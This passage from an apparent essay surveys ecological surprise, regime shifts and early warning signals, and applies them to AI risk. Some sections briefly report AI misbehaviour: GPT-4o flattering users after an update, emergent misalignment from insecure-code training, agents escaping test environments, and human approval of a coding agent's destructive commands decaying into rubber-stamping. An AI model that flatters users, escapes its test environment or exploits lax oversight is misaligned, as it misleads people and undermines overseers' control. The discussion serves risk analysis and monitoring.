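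That is encouraging, because people can change theories and organisations. But the participants could only propose surprises that they had recognised or could imagine, so their collection probably includes too few of the unpredictable kind. Argonne National Laboratory's *Exploring the concept of climate surprises* (1998), a review that drew on fields including military history and humour, concluded more cautiously that some kinds of surprise are unpredictable but that people could anticipate several others.

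In *Adaptive dancing*, Gunderson (2009) wrote about crises in managed systems and sorted surprises by scale and novelty. A local surprise is new to the people it affects but familiar to others, often because those others have worked over a wider area or a longer period. A cross-scale surprise arises when processes at different scales interact, for example when a large disturbance reaches a place that slow local changes have made vulnerable. A truly novel surprise is outside anyone's experience. Each kind calls for a different response. Managers can consult other people about a local surprise and monitor slow changes that might lead to a cross-scale one, but they can prepare for true novelty only by building a general ability to cope.

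Effects can also spread from a small place to a large one. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, gives the example of pink salmon in the Fraser River in British Columbia. Early in the twentieth century, a landslide blocked their migration and nearly eliminated them from the upper basin. In the early 1950s, observers saw a few thousand spawning in one upriver tributary. By the late 1980s, several million were returning to the upper river. A biologist counting fish in the 1950s would have had little reason to think that small group was important.

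In *Understanding and Predicting Ecological Dynamics* (2008), the ecologist Daniel Doak and colleagues classified surprises by what field biologists observe. Dynamic surprises are unexpected changes in the abundance or mix of species. Pattern-based surprises are departures from expected patterns in space or time, such as the contrast between Marcus and Malgas. Intervention-based surprises follow from management or other human disturbance, as when the released lobsters died.

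Filbee-Dexter and colleagues define surprise broadly instead of adding another set of types. Under their definition, a surprise can arise because people fail to anticipate a change, fail to influence an ecosystem as they intended, or discover something that contradicts accepted knowledge. This includes surprises in which nothing happens, such as when a manager closes a coral reef to fishing, expects it to recover, and sees no change. Because the definition is so broad, it gives a manager less guidance on what to do next than Gunderson's scheme does.

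### Where the AI failures fit

The table sorts the three AI cases described earlier using the typologies of Gunderson and of Doak and colleagues.

| Failure | Gunderson | Doak and colleagues | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o after an update | Local | Intervention-based | Some of the people with relevant experience worked at OpenAI |
| Emergent misalignment after training on insecure code | Truly novel | Intervention-based | A narrow change with broad effects also looks cross-scale |
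| Agents escaping test environments | Local, if a surprise at all | Intervention-based | Developers and legislators had already named the danger |

Doak's typology is of little help here because all three cases fall into the same category. An ecologist can separate what a forest does by itself from what it does after somebody sprays it. A language model exists only because people trained it, so nearly any failure follows from an intervention. The closest thing to a dynamic surprise would be a change in how people use a model that its developer has not changed.

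Gunderson's categories separate the cases better, but "scale" loses much of its meaning when applied to AI models. In ecology, it refers to distance (a stream bank or a river basin) and time (a season or a century). Nobody has a map of a model's behaviour that shows which subjects are near coding and which are far from it. Six thousand examples of faulty code changed a model's opinions on unrelated subjects, but without such a map we can't say that a small-scale cause had a large-scale effect.

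Consulting people with more experience, as advised for local surprises, helps only if managers act on the answers. In the flattery case, OpenAI released the update despite its own testers' unease. The case seems to fit better in the Aspen workshop's category of organisations whose decision-making does not suit the problem.

### A survey of surprised ecologists

Doak and colleagues also asked 115 established field ecologists about surprises in their own work, to find out how common surprises are. Of the 58 who replied, 52 had been surprised at least once, and 46 of those 52 thought they could explain the surprise afterwards.

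Ninety per cent of respondents reported a surprise, but half the sample did not reply, and people with a good story may have been more willing to answer. The share for the whole sample would be 45 per cent if none of the 57 non-respondents had ever been surprised, and 95 per cent if all of them had. Even 45 per cent is high enough to show that surprise is a normal part of ecological work.

The survey counted established ecologists who had been surprised at least once in their long careers, so it doesn't show that ecologists are wrong most of the time. If each had run 40 projects, with the same independent chance of a surprise in each, a chance of about one in eighteen per project would be enough for 90 per cent of them to have met at least one. A regulator would need the rate per project, or per model release, to judge how often to expect trouble. The survey cannot provide that rate, and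 published cases are a poor substitute because many surprises go unreported.

The finding that 46 of the 52 ecologists could explain their surprise is harder to interpret. The survey recorded whether they thought they had an explanation, and an untested explanation may be wrong. Explaining an event afterwards is also easier than predicting it, because it requires only a plausible story about a known outcome, while prediction requires picking that outcome from many others. Most surprises may have ordinary causes that a more careful researcher could have anticipated, but this finding doesn't establish that.

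At Marcus Island, for example, the experiments explain well why lobsters could not return, but nobody established why they had disappeared. Local fishermen said that the two islands had similar lobster populations until about twenty years earlier. Barkai and McQuaid suggested in 1988 that a period of low oxygen in the early 1970s might have been responsible. Wilcox reports that Barkai later came to suspect overfishing. Either account sounds reasonable, and either would count as an explanation in a survey.

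Memories of a surprise can also change. Barkai recalled thirty years later that all the lobsters died within about 40 minutes. The original paper reports only that whelks attacked several hundred immediately and that no live lobsters could be found a week later. Doak and colleagues describe the release as an effort to re-establish the species, whereas Barkai remembers it as a student experiment and "a very naive and not really well thought out idea". These differences do not affect the main result, which the repeat releases support, but they affect any judgement about what the researchers expected.

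### Causes in the ecosystem and in what people knew

Filbee-Dexter and colleagues divide the causes of surprise into underlying drivers, which act long before the event, and proximate causes, which act just before it. Proximate causes can be physical, such as a storm, or biological, as when a new species invades or prey begin to kill their predator. Stresses can also combine to do more damage than each would alone, and people can cause surprises, deliberately or not. Observers tend to blame whatever happened last, even when it only added to decades of gradual damage.

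These causes explain what the ecosystem did. An explanation of the surprise must also cover why people expected something else, and Doak and colleagues give three possible reasons. Perhaps nobody had seen the process before, researchers overlooked a process that was already known, or they knew about it but deliberately left it out of their analysis.

Every model must deliberately leave things out. A fish's growth depends on thousands of separate meals, changes in temperature and choices about where to swim, and Walters points out that no modeller can represent them all. Modellers instead use averages and concentrate on a few conditions they presume to be critical, such as the state of the water where eggs are lying. Adding detail can make predictions worse, because each new quantity in the model tends to have less field data behind it. But omission becomes dangerous when averaging hides something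 important that happens in a particular place or at a particular moment. The survival of young marine fish, for example, may depend on short-lived conditions at small fronts and eddies.

Emergent misalignment came from a process that nobody had seen. GPT-4o's flattery fits the overlooked kind fairly well, at least in release testing. Anthropic knowingly left highly persuasive models out of its March 2025 framework. Knowing omissions are the easiest of these to manage, because the people responsible can record each one and the reason for it, then check later whether the reason still holds.

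### Why uncertainty analysis does not cover a missing process

Forecasters usually give each uncertain quantity in a model a range of possible values. They then run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges and report the spread of results. This method can be very informative about the quantities in the model.

Suppose someone had forecast the Marcus Island release this way (all the numbers here are invented):

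survivors = 1,000 × share surviving the journey × share tolerating the water × share finding food

If each share lies between 0.8 and 1, the forecast runs from 512 survivors to 1,000. The real number was apparently zero. The formula omits the share of lobsters that escape the whelks, which has the same effect as setting that share to exactly 1 with no uncertainty. More precise measurements of the other three shares would narrow the range around the wrong answer. Walters makes a related point about fish populations, which modellers also calculate by multiplying survival rates. One badly wrong rate makes the result wrong by the same proportion, however accurate the others are.

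A more careful analyst might compare several whole models, using Bayes' rule to update the probability of each as evidence comes in. This does not solve the problem if the true model is missing from the set. Suppose that, in a milder version of the release, researchers put out 20 lobsters and count the survivors a month later. They start with two models that they consider equally likely. In one, the water is good and each lobster has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. In the other, the water is poor and the chance is 40 per cent. The water is in fact good, but whelks are eating lobsters, and neither model includes whelks.

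Eight lobsters survive and twelve die. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much better one model predicted the result than the other:

odds of poor water to good water = 1 × (0.4 ÷ 0.8)^8 × (0.6 ÷ 0.2)^12 ≈ 2,076

The researchers are now more than 99.9 per cent sure that the water is poor. They will probably wait for it to improve and then release more lobsters among the whelks.

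Their arithmetic was correct. Bayes' rule divides all belief among the models on the list, so evidence against good water counts in favour of poor water. Repeating the release would only make them surer. As data accumulate, the probabilities tend to settle on whichever listed model predicts the data least badly, whether or not it is true.

Statisticians have two standard responses. One is to test the winning model on its own by calculating how often it would produce a result this extreme. The other is to reserve some probability for a hypothesis called "none of these". Data can raise even a small starting probability, but not one of zero. The table applies both methods to the lobsters. It gives "none of these" a starting probability of 1 per cent, splits the rest equally between the two water models, and assumes that under "none of these" every number of survivors from 0 to 20 is equally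 likely. The odds in the second column compare only the two water models.

| Survivors out of 20 | Odds of poor water to good water | Chance of this few survivors if the water is poor | Updated probability of "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,076 to 1 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 2 | About 97 million to 1 | 0.4% | 24% |

With two survivors, both methods work. The poor-water model fits far better than its rival, but it would produce so few survivors in only about one in 280 releases, and the probability of "none of these" rises from 1 to 24 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the odds between the two models would be far more confident in the poor-water model than with eight survivors, even though it fits this result much worse.

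Both methods fail when eight lobsters survive, because the whelks happen to kill as many as poor water would. The check detects nothing unusual, and the probability of "none of these" falls by half. A missing process is hardest to detect when its effects resemble those of a process already on the list.

The reserved hypothesis has other weaknesses. Somebody must decide what it predicts, and the assumption that every count is equally likely was arbitrary. A different assumption would have changed the 24 per cent figure. A high probability of "none of these" also does not identify the missing process or how to deal with it. Its practical use is as a signal to stop and look. Barkai discovered what the whelks were doing by being in the water when they attacked. A count of survivors a month later would not have revealed it.

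People can also explain away a failed check. Wilcox reports that when Barkai's supervisor, George Branch, heard the news, he said "you must have done something wrong". His suspicion was reasonable, and the releases of untagged lobsters addressed one possible error. In another case, according to Aspen Global Change Institute, mistaken assumptions about outlying values delayed the detection of the ozone hole over Antarctica.

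### Models that fit the past and disagree about the future

Walters considers it common, perhaps universal, in applied ecology for models that pass every check against past data to make "violently different predictions" about what a policy will do. This happens when two possible causes have changed together, so managers cannot use historical records to separate their effects.

In British Columbia, the survival of hatchery coho and chinook salmon at sea has declined since the mid-1970s. Over the same period, hatcheries released more fish, and ocean temperatures and currents changed. Supporters of hatcheries attribute the decline to the changes in the ocean. Others suspect that the ocean can feed only so many salmon, so additional hatchery fish reduce the survival of wild ones. Both explanations fit the record. Releasing more fish should help the catch if ocean conditions caused the decline,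 but if crowding did, it may do nothing for the catch and harm wild salmon. Biologists have suggested deliberately varying the releases to find out which explanation is right.

The collapse of the lake trout, which Holling blamed more on fishing than on the sea lamprey, presents the same difficulty. Walters cites an analysis showing that fishing and lampreys increased sharply at about the same time, so nobody can clearly separate their effects, and nutrient enrichment may have contributed too. Saying that all these causes probably mattered doesn't help a manager decide whether to pay for lamprey control. The manager needs to know how much difference lampreys make, which is more uncertain when several causes contribute than when one dominates.

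Historical data can sometimes eliminate a hypothesis. After the Libby Dam was built on the Kootenai River, in the upper Columbia basin, white sturgeon stopped producing enough young to replace themselves. Walters and Josh Korman compared the timing of the failure with what they would expect from three possible causes. Loss of backwater habitat should have caused the failure many years sooner, and a reduction in nutrients due to the dam should have caused it several years later. Only reduced summer flows fitted the dates. The result could spare managers the cost of fertilising the river or rebuilding backwaters to help the sturgeon, but it supports reduced flow only against the other causes included in the model.

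## Slow change, sudden shifts and their warning signs

From 1935 the US Forest Service aimed to control every wildfire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. The policy worked by that measure, since crews put out the great majority of fires while they were small. But frequent low fires had kept the dry pine forests of the American West open by burning off litter and young trees. Without these fires, fuel built up year after year. The few fires that escaped in hot, windy weather could then reach the treetops and kill old pines that had survived many earlier fires.

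Fuel in a forest is a slow variable, a gradually changing quantity that determines how close a system is to a sudden change. In ecology, a regime shift is a large, lasting change from one self-maintaining state to another. Managers who watch only the quantity they control, such as the area burned each year, can miss the slow variable, and their success may make it grow.

### The pathology of command and control

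Holling and Meffe (1996) argued in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* that this happens often enough to count as a pathology. An ecosystem loses resilience when managers reduce its natural variation to make it more predictable, as happened on the African grasslands.

They also argue that a management agency that succeeds early tends to lose sight of its original purpose, cut research and monitoring, and concentrate on efficient control. Industries invest as if the control will last, and the public demands more control. The agency becomes less likely to notice slow change while more people come to depend on it to do so.

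Holling saw the same sequence in the salmon hatcheries of North America's west coast. They quickly produced larger and more predictable catches, so sport and commercial fishers invested more and fished harder. The extra fishing wiped out many of the less productive wild stocks locally. The industry then depended on a few hatchery stocks, whose productivity began to decline.

Spraying against spruce budworm in eastern Canada protected the pulp industry but left the forest open to a worse outbreak. Ludwig (1978) explained this mathematically by separating fast variables from slow ones. Budworm numbers can multiply many times over in a few years, while trees take decades to grow. The analysis first holds the forest fixed and finds the levels at which the insect population would settle. In a forest of middling age there can be two, one low and one at outbreak density. As the forest grows, the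 low level eventually disappears and the insects jump to the high one. Insecticide acts on the fast variable, so it keeps the insects down for a season while the foliage they feed on continues to accumulate.

As a remedy, Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should "retain critical types and ranges of natural variation". For a pine forest, this could mean letting some fires burn and lighting others on purpose. The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows which variation is critical, as is usually the case before a surprise.

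Most of the evidence for the theory comes from cases that ended badly. A fair test would also count the cases where tight control has lasted. For example, cities have controlled bacteria in drinking water for over a century without making their water supplies collapse. *The Pathology of Command and Control*, a later attempt to state the theory formally, argues that even its founding works expressed it inconsistently and informally, which makes it hard to test. By the 1980s, Holling himself had come to think that the pathology was a passing phase, and that a crisis could end it by forcing agencies to learn. I would keep the weaker but still useful claim that managers should ask what a kind of variation is holding in check before they suppress it.

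### Sawgrass, cattail and cod

The shift in the Florida Everglades was visible from the air. Sawgrass, a sedge, covered much of the marsh because it tolerates water with very little phosphorus. In the twentieth century, engineers built canals and levees to protect farms and cities from floods and to supply them with water. These largely worked, but the canals also carried runoff from fertilised fields into the northern marshes, where phosphorus accumulated in the soil for decades while the sawgrass still looked healthy.

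Then cattail took over. Gunderson describes soil phosphorus as the slow variable in this shift and events such as fires, droughts and freezes as triggers. Sawgrass grows back after a fire on poor soil, but on soil enriched with phosphorus, cattail grows faster and shades it out. An observer who saw only the last step might have blamed the fire, though the marsh had recovered from fires for thousands of years. Florida has since limited phosphorus in the marsh water to about 10 parts per billion, but cleaner water does not quickly remove the phosphorus already in the soil.

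The collapse of Canada's northern cod also had a slow part, which misleading catch rates from offshore trawlers hid from some of the people in charge. Cod crowd together as their numbers fall, so trawlers that can find the remaining schools continue to catch fish at a good rate. Inshore fishers, who wait for cod to come to their nets and traps, saw their catches shrink during the 1980s. This is part of why their warnings differed from the official estimates.

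Canada closed the fishery in 1992, at first for two years. It did not recover as quickly as managers expected, and the moratorium lasted until 2024, when Canada set a quota far below the catches of the 1980s.

Carpenter (2002), in *Ecological Futures*, describes a feedback that can keep a fish stock low even after fishing stops. Adults of a harvested fish eat a second species, which eats the harvested fish's young. While adults are plentiful, they keep the second species scarce and enough young survive. Once fishing has removed most of the adults, the second species flourishes and eats nearly all the young. This predation continues after a fishing ban and can prevent the stock from recovering, much as the whelks at Marcus Island prevented the return of lobsters. Carpenter used the idea in a model of fish in Wisconsin lakes, so it does not establish what happened to cod. Scientists have also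 blamed cold water, seals and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat.

### A lake in one equation

Lakes are the best place to see how gradual pressure can cause a sudden and lasting change, because one short equation captures it. *Optimal management and spatial patterns in a distributed shallow lake model* (2015) uses a standard version:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The load, a, is the phosphorus that arrives from farms and sewage. The loss rate, b, is the fraction of the phosphorus in the water that flows out or sinks per unit of time. The last term is the phosphorus that returns from the mud to the water. It is tiny when the water is clean, rises steeply as x approaches 1, and levels off at a value of 1. One reason for the rise is that dead algae use up oxygen as they rot on the bottom, and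 mud without oxygen releases phosphorus. All the quantities are scaled, so they have no everyday units.

The lake is in balance when the load and the recycling together equal the losses. If b is 0.42 and the load rises slowly from zero, phosphorus rises slowly too, and reaches about 0.23 when the load is 0.046. A slightly larger load has no balance point near that level, so phosphorus climbs to about 2.02 and the lake turns green. The table compares this lake with two others that lose phosphorus faster.

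| Loss rate b | Load at which the clear lake tips | Phosphorus before and after | What happens when managers cut the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.046 | 0.23, then 2.02 | Phosphorus falls only to 1.84, even with no load at all |
| 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.34, then 1.28 | The lake clears suddenly once the load is below 0.047 |
| 0.70 | None | Rises steadily, with no jump | Phosphorus falls back along the same path |

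In the middle row, the lake clears only after managers cut the phosphorus load to more than 40 per cent below the level that tipped it. A manager who reversed only the last small increase would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that phosphorus was not the cause.

The first two rows divide at b = 0.5. With no load, a green lake can persist only if recycling replaces everything lost, so that x²/(1 + x²) = bx. Dividing by x gives x/(1 + x²) = b, and the left side peaks at 0.5, when x = 1. If b is greater than 0.5, losses exceed recycling at every level, so the lake eventually clears. A similar calculation shows that the jump disappears when b is above about 0.65.

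*Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999) calls the three kinds of lake irreversible, hysteretic and reversible. In a hysteretic lake, the load must fall below the level that clouded the water before the water will clear. "Irreversible" means only that cutting the load will not clear the water by itself. The first lake will clear and stay clear if managers stop the load and also bring phosphorus below about 0.54 by some other means, such as a chemical that binds it.

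Real lakes have shown this kind of delay. In 1973 a new treatment plant at Shagawa Lake in Minnesota cut the phosphorus entering from outside by 80 per cent. Meyers reports in a case summary for the Resilience Alliance, a research network, that the lake still had oxygen-free conditions in 1981 because its sediment was still releasing phosphorus. Eight years is too short to show whether the change was irreversible or only slow to reverse.

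In the equation, the mud never changes. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) describes a fuller model that tracks phosphorus in the mud as a separate quantity. Strengthening recycling in the simple equation shows why this matters. Suppose managers of the first lake hold the load at 0.04, below the limit of 0.046, while phosphorus builds up in the mud. Once recycling is about 15 per cent stronger than before, the lake tips, even though the managers have kept the load below their limit throughout.

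That study is about several parties using the same lake. Each gets the full benefit of discharging phosphorus, but the total discharge harms all of them. The phosphorus load can therefore rise even if every user knows about the threshold, because no user gains much by discharging less on its own.

### What changes before the shift

In the first lake, the water's appearance reveals little about how much resilience the lake has lost. The next table tracks the lake while it is still clear. The third column shows the smallest sudden addition of phosphorus, from a storm for example, that would tip the lake out of its clear state. The last column shows how long the lake takes to remove about two thirds of a much smaller addition.

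| Load a | Phosphorus in the water | Sudden addition that would tip the lake | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 2.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 6.9 |
| 0.046 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 30 |

Between the last two rows, phosphorus rises by 0.07, which is small compared with the jump to 2.02 that follows. Over that interval, the lake loses about three quarters of its remaining tolerance for shocks, and recovery takes more than four times as long. Near this kind of threshold, Holling's two senses of resilience stop conflicting, because the speed of recovery, which managers can observe, falls together with the size of shock the lake can absorb.

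Ecologists call this critical slowing down. An early warning signal is a trace of it in monitoring data, and the simplest version needs only one more formula. Suppose each day's departure from the average equals r times the previous day's departure plus a new random shock. A lake that recovers quickly forgets yesterday's disturbance, so r is small. In a lake that recovers slowly, r is close to 1. If the shocks have standard deviation s, then

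variance = r² × variance + s²

because the old departures shrink by a factor of r and the shocks add their own variance. Rearranging gives

variance = s²/(1 − r²)

When r is 0.5, the variance is 1.33 times s². When r is 0.9, it is 5.26 times s², almost four times as much, even though the weather is no rougher. Ecologists therefore look for rises in variance and in r, which they call autocorrelation. They usually calculate both over a moving window of recent data.

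The formula also shows how the method can go wrong, since doubling s quadruples the variance while r stays the same. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) warn that a more variable climate can have this effect, and that a change of sensors can distort both statistics. They recommend measuring recovery directly where possible, for instance by disturbing the system slightly and timing its return.

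### The Peter Lake experiments

Peter Lake and Paul Lake in Michigan were once two basins of a single hourglass-shaped lake. Researchers built an earthen dike between them so they could alter one and leave the other alone. Peter covers 2.7 hectares and Paul 1.7, according to *Time scale of resilience loss*, a later analysis of data from the site.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, used the two lakes to test whether warning signals appear in a whole ecosystem. Paul Lake was full of adult largemouth bass. Peter Lake had only 39 and was dominated by small fish that eat plankton. In 2008 and 2009 the team added 42 more bass to Peter Lake in three batches. They expected the bass to breed and to eat the small fish or drive them into hiding. Larger water fleas, which graze on algae, would then increase, and the food web would resemble Paul Lake's.

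The food web changed much as the researchers had predicted. The bass produced about 1,300 young in 2009, the small fish declined, and by August 2010 the two lakes were similar. Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. Its variance in Peter Lake was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and for weeks at a time disturbances hardly faded. These warning signs appeared more than a year before the shift was complete. Paul Lake, which had the same weather, showed no comparable signals.

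The warning signs appeared after the shift had begun. The researchers had added the first bass to the lake the year before, and the food web was already reorganising when the statistics changed. They also knew what shift to expect and had arranged nearly ideal conditions, with a gradual intervention, very frequent measurements and an untouched lake for comparison. They acknowledged these advantages and noted that they had not tested whether anyone could act on a warning in time.

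The group then switched from fish to fertiliser, which can cause blooms of cyanobacteria, often called blue-green algae. In *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*, Carpenter, Batt and colleagues (2015) enriched Peter Lake and a second, darker lake called Tuesday. They counted a rise in variability or autocorrelation as a warning if it was more than two standard deviations above Paul Lake. Peter Lake bloomed after 70 days, and both statistics had crossed that threshold more than 55 days earlier. Tuesday Lake never bloomed. Its autocorrelation rose about 14 days after enrichment started, but its variability did not rise until day 80.

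The team counted Tuesday Lake as a correct forecast of no bloom because they interpreted the two statistics together. This is a sensible rule if adopted before the season starts. Anyone watching autocorrelation alone would have had a false alarm in the second week.

In 2015 the researchers, led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia, fertilised Peter Lake from the beginning of June, left Paul Lake alone, and fertilised a third lake continuously. When the statistics for Peter Lake crossed warning boundaries the team had set in advance, they stopped adding nutrients there. Algae soon declined to about the level in Paul Lake, while the third lake had a large bloom. The University of Virginia quotes Pace as saying the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

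This is the best evidence that a generic signal can prompt a useful response, but it is one intervention in one lake. The researchers could stop the nutrient load overnight because they were adding it themselves, whereas a county government cannot do that with runoff from farms. Contamin and Ellison (2009) examined this problem in a simulated lake and identified the system's inertia, meaning how fast it responds to a change in management, as a key factor in whether a warning is early enough. In *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016), Pace himself says it would be better "to reduce nutrient inputs from the start".

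*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) summarised six of these enrichments. Five led to blooms, and in all but one instance at least one indicator gave warning of the peak, between 1 and 61 days ahead. With one day's warning, a town can put up signs at the beach but probably can't prevent the bloom.

"At least one indicator" is also an easy standard to meet. If a team follows six indicators, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a season, the chance of at least one false alarm is 47 per cent. Real indicators overlap, so the actual figure would be lower. Comparison with Paul Lake helps to control such errors. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found similar signals by comparing different places in an enriched lake before a bloom, but could not detect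 them in an unenriched lake.

### Why past collapses look as if they gave warning

Most claims for early warning signals come from looking back through the data on systems known to have collapsed, rather than from experiments. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this to a Californian trial. An expert told the court that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the court convicted a man who matched it. But in a city of millions several people may match, so the figure was not the probability that he was innocent. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

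To see whether ecologists were making a similar mistake, Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that tended to return to a healthy size but died out if they fell below a threshold. Conditions were constant, so no slow variable was pushing the populations towards collapse and there was nothing for a warning signal to detect. By chance, 266 populations collapsed. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise before those collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

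The reason is that a healthy population can reach the threshold only through an unlucky run of losses. Such a run looks like high autocorrelation and increases the variance. A researcher who studied only the populations that died would think the signals had worked. Anyone using them to forecast would have been wrong, because at the time of the warning each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments, which include the cases where nothing happened. They also fitted a model of a system approaching a threshold, which gave no false alarms on the same 266 populations, though they do not claim it is immune to the bias.

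O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on long records from nine lakes, including some that had not shifted. They first asked whether each lake's plant plankton and animal plankton had gone through a critical transition, a shift in which slow pressure carries a system past a threshold, as in the lake equation. Only four of the eighteen plankton groups seemed to have done so, each in a different lake. In those four lakes, the other group had often changed in some other way or not at all. O'Brien and colleagues call these classifications a best guess, since records alone cannot establish the mechanism.

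Then they measured how often each method correctly distinguished lakes approaching a critical transition from other lakes. They chose the data processing that favoured each method, so the results probably overstate the methods' accuracy. The best approach combined data on several species and had a 59 per cent probability of being right on monthly data and 71 per cent on yearly data. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. The most common approach, which follows one species in a moving window, was right only 29 per cent of the time on yearly data.

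The performance of EWSNet, a machine learning model trained on simulated transitions, shows how fragile such results can be. One version, applied to monthly data, recognised 92 per cent of approaching transitions but only 20 per cent of the cases where none was coming. Another version, whose training data were scaled differently, recognised 12 per cent and 77 per cent respectively. O'Brien and colleagues had 44 data series with a transition and 242 without. On these series, the first version would raise about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones, so 17 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A series picked at random would contain a transition 15 per cent of the time.

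Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) reported more favourable results in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*. Most early warnings performed well in most of the case studies they reviewed, and their review covers far more systems than nine lakes. But if researchers tend to study systems that are known to have tipped, the published record will have the bias that Boettiger and Hastings described. A regulator has to watch many systems, most of which are not about to collapse, so for that purpose I give more weight to the test that included uneventful lakes.

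Cost is another obstacle. Carpenter said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. He added that regime shifts are expensive and hard to reverse.

### Surprises that give no such signal

Even perfect monitoring would miss many surprises, because critical slowing down occurs only when the forces that return a system to balance gradually weaken. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe three other ways for a system to tip. Random fluctuations can carry it across a threshold while those forces are still strong, as in the simulated populations. Conditions can change faster than the system can adjust, though it would have survived the same change at a slower pace. A single large shock, such as a marine heatwave that bleaches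 a coral reef, can also push a system straight into another state.

In some systems, variance and autocorrelation fall instead of rising as the threshold approaches. If slow change narrows the range of safe conditions without weakening the forces that return the system to its usual state, disturbances die away faster, which lowers both statistics. Analysts who test only for a rise would be falsely reassured. Signals can also appear before a smooth, harmless change. Even a genuine signal shows only that stability is declining, not when the shift will happen or what will follow it.

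Whelks killed the lobsters released at Marcus Island. There was no warning sign of this kind beforehand, because the island was already in its other state and nothing was slowly changing. A cod population that stays low after a fishing ban is also stable, so these statistics would have given no warning that cod would fail to recover. Both surprises came from a mistaken belief about how the system worked, which a better theory or a small trial might have corrected.

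### Thresholds in AI training and use

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in small models and found that it arrived abruptly during training. Over a short stretch of the run, a sharp transition inside the model corresponded to a sharp transition in its behaviour. The model could therefore have behaved well in a test early in the run, and a forecast based on the trend up to that point would have missed the change.

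Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found something closer to a warning signal. In some models, the toxic-persona features they had linked to emergent misalignment became more active before behavioural tests detected a problem. A developer could monitor these features during training and pause if their activity rose.

This evidence is promising but narrow. Both teams knew which failure they were looking for, just as the researchers at Peter Lake knew which fish would decline. Researchers also identified the persona features only after the failure they signal, so the features might not respond to a different failure. Neither result shows that rising variance or autocorrelation can warn of a failure nobody has named, which such signals would need to do to be useful for unlisted risks.

 

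The ecological statistics may not transfer directly to AI. They work only when a system returns to balance after small shocks and the pressure on it changes more slowly than it recovers. A released model with fixed weights has no balance to return to after a bad answer. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users was a sudden change by OpenAI, so it resembles a shock more than the slow buildup of phosphorus in a lake. Statistics from the weeks before the release would have described the previous version.

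The people who use AI systems are more likely to change slowly. Suppose a company requires human approval before a coding agent runs a destructive command, as in the sample risk register at the start. In the first month, engineers spend an average of 40 seconds on each request and reject one in twenty. The agent is usually right, so after a year they spend 3 seconds and reject almost none. The register still lists the safeguard as active, and the company has lost no data. But a mistake that an engineer would have caught in the first month is now likely to get through. The company can easily measure approval times and rejection rates. It can also test the safeguard directly by inserting a few harmless but plainly wrong requests and counting how many the engineers reject.

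## Monitoring, reporting and estimating what has not yet been seen

A company will measure how long engineers spend approving an AI agent's commands only if somebody suspects that they are paying less attention. Ecologists have more experience noticing changes that nobody was looking for. In 1977 researchers fenced 24 plots of desert near Portal, Arizona, to study how rodents, ants and plants affect one another. On some plots, the holes in the fence were too small for kangaroo rats but let in all the other rodents, while control plots had larger holes. The team has trapped, identified and weighed the rodents every month since.

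Twelve years after the kangaroo rats had gone, tall grasses on those plots were about three times as dense as before, rodents typical of dry grassland had moved in, and the shrubland was turning into grassland. Kangaroo rats probably hold grass back by eating large seeds and disturbing the soil. Most field studies last two or three years, according to *The end of long-term ecological data?* (Blumstein, 2025). A study of that length at Portal would have ended long before the shift and might have reported that kangaroo rats had little effect on the vegetation.

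The result may not apply everywhere. Portal lies in a natural transition zone between desert scrub and grassland, where a small change could shift the vegetation from one to the other, and researchers elsewhere have found mixed evidence that native rodents control such shifts. The plots have also continued to change. A species of pocket mouse established itself in the 1990s, and for a time other rodents did much of what the kangaroo rats had done. *Maintenance of community function through compensation breaks down over time* (2022) reports that this did not last, so someone who had stopped trapping in 2000 would have drawn the wrong conclusion a second time.

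### What improves the odds of noticing

Lindenmayer, Likens and colleagues (2010) drew the advice in *Improved probability of detection of ecological "surprises"* from four research programmes they led, each of which had run for more than 25 years. One was at Hubbard Brook, a forest in New Hampshire. The first rain sample collected there, in July 1963, was highly acidic (pH 3.7). Nobody had expected this, and it took decades of further sampling to establish the trend, the cause and the consequences. Later, the forest unexpectedly stopped growing and began to release carbon, because acid rain had washed calcium and other nutrients out of the soil. The researchers made the connection because separate lines of work at the site measured water chemistry and the trees.

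Their first two recommendations, to keep studies going for a long time and to run different kinds of research in the same place, follow from cases like this. They also advise ecologists to start with good questions and a conceptual model of the ecosystem, know the older literature, and design experiments carefully with statisticians' help.

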